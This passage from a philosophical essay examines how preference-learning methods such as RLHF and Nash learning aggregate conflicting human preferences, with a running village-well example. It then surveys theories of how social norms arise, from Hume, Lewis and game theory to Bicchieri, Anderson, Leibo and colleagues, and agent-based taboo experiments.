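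These proofs each construct a case where something goes wrong, but they don't show how often that happens. Large neural networks are also far more flexible than the models in the proofs. Some evidence from real data comes from Nasipuri and colleagues, who developed a method that penalises a linear reward for overruling unanimous or majority preferences. On a dataset that records each annotator's choices, the method reduced such violations by 16% compared with standard training, but didn't eliminate them.

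### How far a system can fall short of the average

A method that breaks voting conditions might still be acceptable if it left people well off on average, but preference comparisons can't ensure this because they don't show how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot, in general, identify the option with the highest average utility. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most comparisons then go against mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This spares most users a small annoyance but seriously harms the minority who need the money.

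Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model of their own, and that the number of comparisons grows without limit. Their bounds use the quantity

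*D* = (*β*/2) · (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*))

which is about 1.08 when *β* is 1, 2.5 when *β* is 5, and 5 when *β* is 10.

| Method | Distortion if training may change the system freely | Distortion if the system must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person and many options | At least *D* | At least *D* |
| RLHF | At most *D*², and at least about *β* when *β* is large | Can grow exponentially with *β* |
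| Nash learning | *D* | *D* |

At a *β* of 5, then, even the best method can guarantee only about 40% of the achievable average utility. The case behind this bound has a small minority who badly want one option and a large majority who mildly prefer anything else. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every comparison between two options splits evenly. The minority's favourite has the highest average utility, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the other options. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because people with weak preferences sometimes pick the option they like less, and those mistakes are the only evidence of how strongly people feel.

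Nash learning from human feedback does not use a reward model. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat, on average, in head-to-head votes. In the village, it would always recommend A, which wins both its head-to-head votes. The guarantee covers only the worst case, and a method with a weaker guarantee can do better in other cases. With the utilities assumed earlier, A gives households an average utility of 0.55, while the Borda winner, B, gives them 0.725.

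In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) achieve the bound *D* for every group of users at once by giving different groups different answers. They tested this method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best single mixture would have been 1.08 times as good as what the group got from this method, and 1.28 times as good as what it got from Nash learning.

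This is a sensible way to serve coffee, but at the well it would mean telling small households to follow rule A and large ones to follow rule B. The small households would take 1,100 litres and the large ones more than 900, so the well would run dry. The village needs a single rule that everyone follows, including those who prefer another.

### A ranking that nobody holds

In the village, the Borda count produces the ranking B, A, C, which none of the 100 households holds. Gölz and colleagues similarly describe the single user implied by a reward model as "mythical". A social norm needs actual people who regard it as obligatory, but the Borda ranking can exist without anyone in the village having heard of it.

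Suppose a neighbour tells a small household that B scored 145 points and A scored 110. The household can accept the arithmetic and still ask why it should draw less water. Its ranking already reflects any concern it has for what its neighbours want, and it still put A first. A sanction it fears would give it a reason to comply while someone is watching, but the village could attach the same sanction to any of the three rules.

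The preferences counted did not include a moral norm about what to do with them. A utilitarian would supply one, that the household ought to follow whichever rule best satisfies everyone's preferences, and that norm may be true.

Unanimity wouldn't be enough for a shared norm either. All 100 households would rather everyone kept to 20 litres than have the well run dry, so any method that meets the Pareto condition ranks the limit higher. But each household would like it even better if it took 30 litres while the others kept to the limit. No household has been outvoted, yet the ranking doesn't give any of them a duty to forgo the extra 10 litres.

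### Can a village have preferences?

In *Conflict and Social Agency* (1982), the philosopher Isaac Levi examines the economist James Buchanan's objection that Arrow was wrong to expect society to be rational in the way a person is. Buchanan argued that if only individuals have ends, a "social value scale as such simply does not exist", so it makes no sense to complain that it is inconsistent. If society is a being with values of its own, we can judge its rationality only by those values. He concluded that in either case we cannot test society's rationality against a ranking built from individual preferences.

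Levi replies that economists already treat families and firms as agents with preferences. He adds that a group can aim at the good of its members, just as a person can aim at the good of other people, so a group's preferences can depend on its members' preferences without contradiction. Levi seems right about the logic, and a village council that decides on everyone's behalf might well be such an agent. But a developer does not create a group agent by fitting a reward model to 100 households' answers, so Buchanan's doubt still applies to the score.

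Arrow answered Buchanan differently. He said that people may agree on a rule for making decisions because it is convenient and necessary, "without its outcomes being treated as evaluations by anyone in particular". Levi finds this evasive, since it implies a choice that nobody makes. But Arrow's answer is more promising for explaining norms, because it requires only that the villagers have agreed to abide by the count, even if none of them holds the ranking B, A, C.

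### Accepting the procedure

People often abide by results they dislike. A household that wanted A may follow B because it thinks the count was fair. Villagers who distrust counting could instead pick a household at random and adopt its favourite rule, which would give A a 55% chance and B a 45% chance. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences in such a lottery. Either procedure, if fair, could give the losers a reason to comply.

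But the households' rankings of A, B and C don't show whether they accept the procedure. The villagers may already believe that people should abide by a fair vote. If so, the vote is very useful, because they can use that norm to establish one about water, and later others about grazing or firewood. The vote's authority would still come from a belief they held before voting.

Alternatively, the households could rank the procedures too. Arrow might have approved, since he wanted a theory of social welfare to include people's "values about values". The small households would presumably prefer head-to-head majority voting, which gives them A, and the large ones would prefer a Borda count, which gives them B. If the village votes on the procedure, majority voting wins by 55 to 45. The large households can then ask why they should accept that result, and another vote on how to choose procedures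 would only raise the same question.

Suppose instead that all 100 households rank the lottery first, so there is no disagreement to resolve. A household that loses may still not want to honour the result. It will feel bound only if it also accepts that people should keep their agreements, whether for the reasons contractualists give or for others. This moral norm doesn't come from the household's preference for the lottery.

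Raters are in a weaker position than these villagers. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that standard training largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile conflicting preferences. A rater who disagrees with the resulting system has usually not agreed to a Borda count or any other way of reconciling them.

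## Can norms arise among people whose preferences stay fixed?

A village vote about water binds only those who already think people should abide by fair votes, and they can't have got that belief from a vote. Many philosophers and economists think such norms can grow out of self-interest. They model people with fixed preferences who interact repeatedly, and try to show that shared rules will emerge without anyone designing them.

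### Hume's account

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume gave this idea its classic form in *Of the origin of justice and property*. He thought people need rules about property only because goods are scarce and generosity is limited. He gave air and water as examples of plentiful things that people leave in common, though water can become scarce in a drought.

Hume argues that each person can see that it is in his interest to leave other people's goods alone, as long as they do the same for him. Once people have shown each other that they see this, they start to act on it without promising anything, just as two men rowing a boat keep time without a promise. The rule gains strength slowly, as people suffer from breaking it and grow more confident that others will keep it. In Hume's view, kindness towards strangers is far too weak to hold back greed, and only greed itself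 can do so, when people notice that they get more from a stable society than from taking other people's goods.

Hume recognized that someone who returns a fortune to a miser may harm the public and impoverish himself. He answers that the whole scheme of rules still leaves every individual better off, because society would collapse without it. But a household at the village well can agree with that and still wonder whether to keep the rule tonight. Hume compares everyone keeping the rule with nobody keeping it, while the household is deciding whether to break a rule that everyone else will keep.

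Hume separately explains why people come to call keeping the rule a virtue, and his explanation relies on sympathy. In a large society, people easily forget what they gain from order, but they still notice when somebody else's cheating hurts them. They dislike even cheating that doesn't affect them, because they sympathise with the victims, and they learn to judge their own conduct in the same way. Hume considers this sympathy too weak to control people's passions but strong enough to make them praise and blame.

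### Lewis's definition of a convention

In 1969 the American philosopher David Lewis turned Hume's sketch into a definition. He used game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's result depends on what others do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention in a group if, every time the situation comes up:

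- everyone conforms to the pattern;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that everybody conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- there is an alternative pattern that everyone would prefer everybody to follow, provided that at least all but one followed it.

Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

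The village's timetable for drawing water, with the eastern households at dawn and the western ones at dusk, fits this definition. It is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour. It can start and last without any change in what people want.

Which timetable people choose may depend on which option happens to stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would go to meet a friend in New York on a given day if they couldn't talk beforehand, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Lewis thought a convention starts with an obvious choice like this, an agreement or luck, and that each time people follow it, the precedent makes the same choice more obvious.

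Lewis also explained how a convention could become a norm. A western household that turns up at dawn acts against its own preferences and its neighbours'. Lewis says that, other things being equal, people ought to do what satisfies both their own preferences and other people's. So the household ought to have come at dusk, and its neighbours will tend to reproach or distrust it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replies that this shows only a tendency, since rational people could follow such a convention without regarding it as a norm. Lewis also assumes an "ought" as a premise, so his argument can't explain where every "ought" comes from.

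The 20-litre limit is a harder case because it fails Lewis's fourth condition. When everyone else keeps to the limit, each household would rather take 30 litres.

### The well as a Prisoner's Dilemma

Two neighbours, East and West, share a small well of their own. Every day, each either keeps to the limit or overdraws. The table shows how good each result is for East and then for West.

| | West keeps to the limit | West overdraws |
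|---|---|---|
| East keeps to the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| East overdraws | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If West keeps to the limit, East gets 5 by overdrawing and 3 by restraint. If West overdraws, East gets 1 by overdrawing and 0 by restraint. West faces the same payoffs, so each does better by overdrawing whatever the other does. Both overdraw and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

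According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 1977 that problems of this type generate the norms that solve them. East and West keep ending up with 1, so they have good reason to want a rule backed by sanctions.

This explains what the limit is good for, but a village may need a norm and never get one. Many norms are also harmful, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities, so we can't assume that a norm exists because it solves a problem. We still need to know how East and West could get from 1 to 3.

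### Meeting again tomorrow

One way norms can arise is through retaliation. Suppose East and West expect to share the well indefinitely, and each plans to keep to the limit until the other overdraws, and then to overdraw for ever. The discount factor, *δ*, is the weight they put on tomorrow's result compared with today's. At a *δ* of 0.9, a benefit tomorrow counts for 90% as much as the same benefit today. *δ* is lower if they are impatient or think one of them may move away.

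If East keeps to the limit, it gets 3 every day, which is worth

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*)

If East overdraws today, it gets 5 and then 1 every day after that:

5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Restraint is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 1/2.

East can believe the threat, because once East is overdrawing permanently, West does better by overdrawing too. Both neighbours keep to the limit even though their preferences haven't changed and neither has come to care about the other or about fairness.

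Under permanent retaliation, a single mistake ends restraint for ever. The economist Robert Sugden describes a more forgiving plan, a version of "tit-for-tat". After a breach, the victim overdraws for a fixed number of days without the offender retaliating, and then both return to the limit. If the retaliation lasts one day, a breach brings East 5 today and 0 tomorrow, compared with 3 on both days. East therefore does at least as well by showing restraint if 3 + 3*δ* ≥ 5, so *δ* must be at least 2/3.

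The same reasoning also supports many other arrangements. If each neighbour expects the other to overdraw every day whatever happens, both will, and neither can gain by stopping alone. Or suppose East overdraws every second day while West always keeps to the limit, and any departure from this pattern sets off permanent overdrawing. East averages 4 a day and West averages 1.5. At a *δ* of 0.9, West still does better by accepting this than by overdrawing, which would bring it at most one good day and then 1 a day for ever. Game theorists have proved general results of this kind, known as folk theorems, for many indefinitely repeated games.

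Retaliation is also hard to target in a village of 100 households. If one household overdraws, the others can retaliate at the well only by overdrawing too, which hurts everyone who kept to the limit.

### Letting strategies compete

Repeated games show that restraint can last once people expect it. Evolutionary models try to show how it could spread among people who never work any of this out. In a simple version called replicator dynamics, a strategy becomes more common when it does better than average and less common when it does worse:

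d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*)

Here *x* is the share of people who use the strategy, *f* is their average payoff, and *f̄* is the average for the whole population.

Suppose a large population splits into pairs, and each pair plays the well game with a *δ* of 0.9. Some people follow the permanent retaliation plan and the rest always overdraw. Two retaliators get 30 each over the whole game, and two overdrawers get 10 each. When a retaliator is paired with an overdrawer, the retaliator gets 9 and the other gets 14. If *x* is the share of retaliators in the population, retaliators average 9 + 21*x* and overdrawers average 10 + 4*x*. Retaliators therefore take over if they start as more than 1/17 of the population, and die out if they start as less.

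The philosopher Brian Skyrms uses such models to explain how conventions of property and language could arise by chance, without Lewis's obvious choices. He also shows that splitting a windfall evenly is evolutionarily stable, meaning a few people who try something else can't displace it. He claims that this explains the origin of our concept of justice. In *Beyond Homo Economicus* (2000), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects that such a model explains how common a behaviour is, but not why people consider an uneven split unfair rather than merely unexpected.

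It is also unclear why people would follow these dynamics. Animals that do well leave more offspring, but people act on their beliefs and desires. Some modellers answer that people copy those who seem to be doing well. This is plausible for farming methods, but perhaps less plausible for moral scruples.

The economist Ken Binmore describes how a way of judging evolved, rather than a way of acting. In his account, humans evolved to settle questions of fairness by asking what they would want if they had an equal chance of being anyone involved. This requires comparing being one person in one position with being another person in a different position. Binmore thinks people must come to share these comparisons for the method to work.

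Anderson credits Binmore with treating fairness as a motive in its own right, but she doubts his history. He uses the example of a couple negotiating the terms of their marriage, but for most of history the woman's male relatives negotiated those terms with the husband and his male relatives. Binmore also suggests that powerful people gave less to people of lower rank because they thought them less sensitive to hardship. Anderson replies that the powerful rarely believed this and instead thought that their inferiors' interests counted for little.

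Preferences are also fixed only in a loose sense in Binmore's account, because the motives common in the population change over generations even if each person's motives stay the same for life.

### Preferences that depend on expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri keeps preferences fixed in a different way, by making them conditional. On her account, people prefer to follow a social norm if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. They may also believe that these others are ready to punish them if they don't. Without these beliefs, the same people may ignore the norm.

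She puts this into a utility function, which in outline is

*U* = *π* − *k* · *L*

Here *π* is the person's material payoff, like the numbers in the table, and *k* is their sensitivity to the norm. *L* is the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes anyone other than the violator.

Suppose the norm is that each neighbour keeps to the limit if the other does. If East overdraws while West keeps to the limit, West gets 0 instead of 3, so *L* is 3 and East's utility is 5 − 3*k*. Keeping to the limit would give East 3, so it is a best reply to West's restraint when 3 ≥ 5 − 3*k*, that is, when *k* is at least 2/3.

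If both neighbours overdraw, neither has broken this norm, so they still get 1 each and neither gains by stopping alone. For people who are sensitive enough, the norm turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a game with two equilibria, and their expectations determine which one they reach. In Bicchieri's formula, the victim of a breach minds it too, so with a *k* of 1, a neighbour who keeps to the limit alone gets −3. East should then keep to the limit only if it thinks West is at least 80% likely to do the same.

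The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) that fits this account. One player proposed how to divide $10, and the other could accept or reject the proposal. The proposer could split the money evenly, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin decide between those two divisions. Most players believed that most others considered both the even split and the coin fair. Proposers used the coin most when the other player would know they had. When the other player couldn't tell a coin toss from a deliberate choice, proposers most often kept the $8.

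Conditional preferences also complicate preference learning. If developers collect comparisons while people trust each other to keep to the limit, the data won't show what the same people would prefer if they lost that trust, even though only their expectations would have changed.

Bicchieri's account explains how a norm holds once people have the right expectations, but not how they come to have them. It also starts with people who already give the norm some weight. A household with a *k* of 0 would overdraw regardless of what its neighbours expected, unless it feared punishment. In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless objects more fundamentally that theories like Bicchieri's wrongly treat individuals' attitudes and preferences as prior to social norms and then define the norms in terms of them.

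### Anderson's objections

Anderson thinks people follow norms mainly because they believe they ought to. She argues that conventions, repeated games and sanctions can't replace that belief if people are purely self-interested.

Conventions explain things like the timetable, but in most social problems somebody is tempted to deviate. The political scientist Russell Hardin tried to extend the idea to organisations. He argued that members of the US Congress put up with its committees, even when these block bills that a majority wants, because changing the system would be too burdensome for each of them. Anderson replies that this assumes members want to pass laws, when purely self-interested members could just collect their salaries. Voters might remove them from office, but then Hardin would have to explain why self-interested people bother to vote.

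Anderson thinks repeated-game models predict less cooperation than people show. She cites experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which participants played firms or workers for real money. Firms offered a wage and asked for a level of effort, but they could enforce only part of that effort. A self-interested worker would do the enforceable minimum, and a firm that foresaw this would pay no more than that minimum was worth.

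Instead, firms commonly offered considerably more. Workers responded with considerably more effort than they had to, though less than the firms had asked for. When firms had the chance, they also paid to punish shirkers and reward hard workers they had no prospect of dealing with again, so the threat of future retaliation can't explain this behaviour.

A defender could say that people bring habits into the laboratory from a life of repeated dealings. Anderson considers a similar defence of conventions and replies that cooperation is not a habit because it varies too much with circumstances, such as how much people trust each other and how badly they would suffer if others let them down. This reply seems a little hasty, since habits can depend on circumstances too. But a habit of paying to punish strangers would itself need explaining.

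Repetition doesn't always help self-interested people either. Suppose two villagers both want the last bucket of the day, and each would rather give way than fight. They could avoid fighting by letting whoever already holds the bucket keep it. Sugden's models show that if people care only about material gains, even slight uncertainty about what others stand to gain can often lead everyone to fight.

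Sanctions burden the people who impose them. A household that confronts an overdrawer loses a morning and risks a feud, while the whole village benefits, so each household would rather leave the job to another. The neighbours could punish anyone who fails to punish, but they would need a reason to do that too, and so on without end. Anderson adds that people rarely punish others for failing to punish, and that they often frown on tattling. Penalties also don't predict behaviour very well. Among Swiss taxpayers, neither the chance of detection nor the size of the penalty predicts how much people evade.

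Self-interest can sometimes support punishment despite the regress. In the two-neighbour game, West loses nothing by retaliating, because overdrawing is already its best reply to East's overdrawing. In a long game, self-interest can in theory support even punishment that harms the punisher, if a single rule treats anyone who fails to punish as another offender. But people would have to keep track of who has punished whom, and Anderson is probably right that they seldom do.

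### Why would anyone punish?

If sanctions were all that mattered, people could keep enforcing a norm that nobody believed in. The economist Timur Kuran thinks this happened for a time in communist Eastern Europe, where people who had lost faith in the system wrongly believed others still supported it. The norms that sustained the regimes collapsed once everyone knew nobody believed in them.

Anderson concludes that sanctions can't get started unless most people, or at least an influential few, accept the norm. Her central argument builds on this. If believing in the limit gives a household a reason to make sacrifices to punish others, it also gives the household a reason to make the sacrifices needed to keep to the limit itself. Sanctions then only supplement a motive people already have.

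Sugden's theory contains a possible reply, because its sanction is resentment, which people feel without deciding to and without giving anything up. People resent those who frustrate their expectations and harm their interests, and most people feel uneasy when others resent them. Sugden asks why, on a crowded train, he doesn't take the seat of a passenger who has gone to the toilet. She would resent it, the other passengers would take her side, and the prospect of so much ill will deters him.

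Anderson answers that the other passengers have lost nothing, so their resentment must be impartial. If Sugden shares their feelings, he should reproach himself for taking the seat, and this self-reproach could stop him without their resentment. If he doesn't care about the passenger's interests, it is hard to see why he would care about her feelings. Sugden might doubt that self-reproach is strong enough, but Anderson asks "why should the reproach of others be more powerful?"

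Hume gives part of a fairly good answer to her question. People notice other people's cheating more readily than their own, and a feeling strong enough to make them blame a neighbour may be too weak to make them give up ten litres of water. Blaming someone also takes little effort. If all 100 households care a little about the limit, that might not be enough to make any of them keep to it, but the disapproval of 99 neighbours could be.

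So Anderson seems right that somebody has to accept the norm, but it doesn't follow that acceptance is the main reason people follow it. Bicchieri also points out in *The Rules We Live By* that people sometimes obey a norm with no obvious incentive and no personal commitment to what it stands for.

Anderson's argument about resentment itself is stronger. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge had objected that frustrated expectations alone produce only irritation. A household that finds the well low after a hot week is irritated, but it feels resentment if it thinks somebody took water they had no right to. Sugden wants to keep such moral judgements out of a scientific explanation. Anderson replies that he only has to report that people make these judgements, not decide whether they are true. If she and Mansbridge are right, resentment can't explain why people first regarded the limit as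 binding, because people who resent a breach already regard the limit as binding.

### What happens when people can punish

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which Reuben and Riedl (2013) used a public goods game to test how much punishment matters. In this game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot. If four players share a pot that doubles in value, for example, each coin a player puts in returns two coins to the group but only half a coin to her, so she earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

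Reuben and Riedl compared groups whose members were alike with groups whose members differed in how much money they had, how much they could contribute to a shared pot or how much they benefited from it. Without punishment, every group drifted towards contributing nothing. When members could punish each other, a substantial share of the groups settled on everyone contributing as much as possible. Other groups settled on contributions that were fair relative to what other members gave. Reuben and Riedl also surveyed people outside the groups, who had clear but conflicting views about the right rule.

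This counts against the claim that sanctions are merely a supplement. The players probably had views about fairness too, yet without punishment those views did not keep contributions up. But Fehr and Gächter's firms paid to punish workers when they had nothing to gain from it, which pure self-interest doesn't explain. Together, the experiments suggest that norms need some people who will punish on principle, and that many others comply because of these punishers.

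Incentives can also weaken a norm. The economist Bruno Frey reports that residents of a Swiss town that was a possible site for nuclear waste were less willing to accept the waste when the government offered them compensation. If a sense of duty and a liking for money were simply two items in a fixed utility function, the offer should have made them more willing.

Frey thinks the offer reduced people's sense of control and hurt their self-esteem. Anderson suggests that instead of deciding as citizens where their country should put its waste, people began to think as owners naming a price for a clean town. Either explanation would fit the result, and both imply that a payment can have effects besides adding a benefit.

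Anderson's own explanation of norms draws on Gilbert's idea that a group consists of people who think of themselves as "we" and as jointly committed to something. A child who sees herself as part of a family does her chores because the family has to get them done, without needing pay or praise. This describes acceptance better than fear of the neighbours does. But it doesn't explain how people come to think of themselves as "we", and a theory that takes their preferences as given can't explain that either.

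### How far fixed preferences go

Fixed preferences can explain regular behavior. East and West will keep to the limit if they expect to meet again, care enough about the future and expect each other to retaliate. Fixed preferences are much less useful for predicting which pattern they will settle on, because that depends on their expectations, history and luck.

The case for acceptance is weaker. Sanctions can spread a norm from people who accept it to people who don't, and Bicchieri's conditional preferences can explain why compliance rises and falls with trust. But the accounts that come closest to explaining acceptance all assume that people already care about others, about what they owe others, or about what others think they owe. Hume assumes sympathy, Sugden assumes unease at other people's resentment, and Bicchieri assumes sensitivity to the norm. Rational choice theory allows any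 of these to count as a fixed preference, but a theory that includes one assumes part of what it was supposed to explain.

These models cannot be used to determine whether a norm is valid. If the neighbours are patient enough, an arrangement in which East overdraws every second day is as stable as one in which both keep to the limit. Punishment can also protect bad arrangements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Abbink and colleagues (2017) in which punishment kept inefficient norms in place.

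The family that the village bars from the well is in a worse position than West. It can't retaliate by overdrawing, because it draws no water, so the other 99 households may have no self-interested reason to let it in. The philosopher David Gauthier argues that rational people keep agreements that benefit them, but even if he is right, that would help the family little, because nobody needs to make an agreement with it.

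## Can norms arise among agents who shape one another's preferences?

In a model with fixed preferences, a household that gives no weight to the 20-litre limit will overdraw whenever it can get away with it, and will never come to care about the limit. In a real village, its children would grow up among neighbours who praise restraint and sneer at greed, and might well come to think overdrawing shameful. If preferences can change like this, a theorist might be able to explain why people care about a norm instead of assuming that they do.

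### When a norm becomes a preference

Social scientists call this change internalization. A person internalizes a norm when she comes to want to keep it for its own sake, rather than just to earn praise or avoid blame. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* treats this as a matter of degree and suggests measuring it by how much someone's compliance depends on outside rewards. By this test, the household that thinks overdrawing is wrong has internalized the limit, unlike the one that leaves water only because it fears the neighbours. But the household that leaves water because it dislikes the taste would also pass, so the test works only for people who are tempted to break the norm.

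Bicchieri's formula shows what internalization could add. With the payoffs used for East and West, a neighbour who expects the other to keep to the limit will do the same once her sensitivity to the norm, *k*, reaches 2/3. Suppose East starts with a *k* of 0, and each week of praise and blame closes a tenth of the remaining gap between *k* and 1. After *n* weeks,

*k* = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

which passes 2/3 in the eleventh week. Until then, West needs sanctions to keep East in line. After that, East will keep to the limit without them as long as it expects West to do so. The weekly rate is invented, but at any steady rate the sanctions eventually leave behind a motive that can replace them. Somebody still has to do the praising and blaming in the first ten weeks.

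Laws and institutions seem able to change attitudes as well. American states legalised gay marriage at different times, which gave researchers a natural experiment. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) cites the results as evidence that legalisation changed what people thought. A follower of Stigler and Becker could reply that it changed only people's incentives to voice an opinion. The difference in timing can show that the laws had an effect, but it can't rule out this explanation.

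Picking up a preference from others isn't enough to make a norm. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* describes female fruit flies that watched other females mate and then chose males of the same colour. The preference spread until the population had what the original researchers called "local traditions". The flies learn their preferences from one another and their behaviour is regular, but presumably no fly thinks a female who picks another colour has done anything wrong.

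### Acting by completing patterns

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, have a much more ambitious theory of socially formed preferences. They want their model to produce people's values, mostly from the approval, disapproval and habits that people encounter, rather than take those values as given. They attribute the vast majority of behaviour to social causes, though they accept that biology and the physical world explain some of it, since people would avoid picking up hot coals in any society.

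They model a person as if she had a language model in her head. She has a memory, a workspace that holds whatever is relevant at the moment, and a network that predicts what comes next. To decide what to do, she answers three questions, which Leibo and colleagues take from March and Olsen's "logic of appropriateness":

- What kind of situation is this?
- What kind of person am I?
- What does a person like me do in a situation like this?

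Her answer to the last question is her action. In their example, Alice decides what to eat without calculating a utility. She is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana instead. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden has the same effect, but it will also affect what she does around apples on many other occasions.

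Preferences come in as a description of what the network does. In a context *u*, Alice prefers *x* to *y* if she is more likely to choose *x*:

*P*(*x* | *u*) > *P*(*y* | *u*)

This resembles the choice model behind preference learning, but it reverses the order of explanation. A developer who uses the Bradley–Terry model assumes that people have values and infers them from choices. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, the probabilities come from Alice's past, and her "values" are a summary of those probabilities.

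The theory also allows for internalization. Someone who keeps hearing praise for eating vegetables may at first have to remind herself that she is a vegetarian. With repetition, the network learns the pattern and she no longer needs the reminder. News that meat is on sale then makes no difference to her.

People belong to several groups, which can influence them in conflicting ways. Leibo and colleagues imagine someone choosing a holiday. Her health-conscious side prefers the beach to the mountains, her adventurous side prefers the mountains to a foreign city, and her intellectual side prefers the city to the beach. Her preferences are circular, like those of the village that voted on three rationing rules. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply Arrow's theorem to a single person. A dictatorship then corresponds to a fanatic who follows one influence in everything. If they are right, Arrow's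 approach has a problem even before votes are combined, because he assumed that each voter has a consistent ranking.

Leibo and colleagues also point out that people pass on their preferences incompletely. Suppose half the adults around a child want each household to draw 10 litres, with 20 as their second choice and 30 as their last, while the other half have the opposite ranking. Adults usually mention only their favourite, so the child hears about 10 and 30 but never learns that 20 is nobody's last choice. They suggest that this is one way a community can become polarized.

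### Precedent and disapproval

Lewis defined a convention by what people prefer and expect. Leibo and colleagues instead follow the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who defined it as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. They imagine someone who says "hello" when she answers the phone, and replace her memories of people doing so with memories of people saying "duck duck duck". Her "hello" is conventional if she would now say "duck duck duck", and if replacing more of her memories would make her more likely to say it.

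By this definition, people can follow a convention without gaining anything from it. But Leibo and colleagues accept that precedent alone can't stop people from doing something they would otherwise do, such as taking 30 litres. Stopping them requires sanctions, which in their theory include any words or actions that convey approval or disapproval. They define a behaviour as normative when a widespread convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The convention has to extend to strangers. One author grew up in a family that made everyone wash their hands on coming home, but this rule doesn't count as a norm because only the family enforced it.

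So the convention at the well is to scold people who overdraw, and villagers follow it because that is what people there do. This lets Leibo and colleagues answer the regress of punishers that Anderson described, since on their account people can punish out of precedent, much as they say "hello". Punishing is also often easy, because the disapproval doesn't have to reach the offender. A household that hears gossip about someone else's overdrawing learns what the village disapproves of without a confrontation. People have to learn how to punish as well as what to punish, and *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that the rules for how to punish vary substantially between societies.

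Leibo and colleagues add two conjectures. The first is that groups will tend to keep their norms, because each act of disapproval is a further precedent for disapproving. The second is that newcomers will adopt a group's norms, because they see others scolded for a behaviour, begin to avoid it, and later scold others for it.

The theory explains regular behaviour well, but it assumes that people are inclined to follow precedent and to do less of whatever draws disapproval. The second inclination closely resembles Sugden's unease at other people's resentment. Leibo and colleagues could say that anyone who grows up around people will have noticed that those who get scolded usually stop, and will complete the pattern by stopping too. This would work for a newcomer, or for a chatbot trained on human writing, but the first villagers had no such pattern to complete. To explain how norms begin,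 the theory relies on some pattern becoming more common by chance and then reinforcing itself. That is a good explanation of how people settled on "hello", but a less convincing one for a limit that every household is tempted to break.

The account explains less about acceptance. On this definition, a norm can exist even if nobody believes in it, as in Kuran's example of communist Eastern Europe. Disapproval may not involve any belief about right and wrong either. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, much of it is probably very simple. People like familiar behaviour, so they feel good and act friendly when they see it, and feel bad and act unfriendly when they don't. A villager might scowl at an overdrawer for much the same reason she scowls at a strange hat. If so, she feels the irritation that Mansbridge distinguished from resentment.

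Leibo and colleagues do not try to show that norms are valid. They write that a behaviour would stop being inappropriate if people stopped treating it as inappropriate, and that being appropriate is not the same as being fair. That is reasonable for table manners, but anyone who thinks it is wrong to let a stranger die of thirst will deny that it would become acceptable if the whole village stopped minding.

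### Poisonous berries and pointless taboos

Experiments with artificial agents are useful here because researchers decide what the agents start with. This lets researchers check how much of a norm they built in and how much came from the agents' interactions.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn by trial and error while foraging for berries. An earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020), explains that one kind of berry is poisonous but has delayed effects, so an agent that falls ill has trouble working out why. The agents do better when this berry is taboo, meaning that other agents punish those that eat it, because the punishment helps them connect the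 berry with harm.

When the researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry, the agents learned to punish violations and obey taboos faster and more reliably. The pointless rule seems to give them extra practice at enforcing and following rules in general. The group did better in the middle stages of learning, so the rule may mostly help by speeding up learning.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had reached a similar result with a mathematical model, in which groups with more silly rules get higher payoffs as long as the rules impose no burden. One plausible reason is that silly rules give people more chances to see whether their neighbours enforce rules. Someone who sees a villager reprimanded for wearing the wrong hat to the well learns something about what would happen if she drew too much water.

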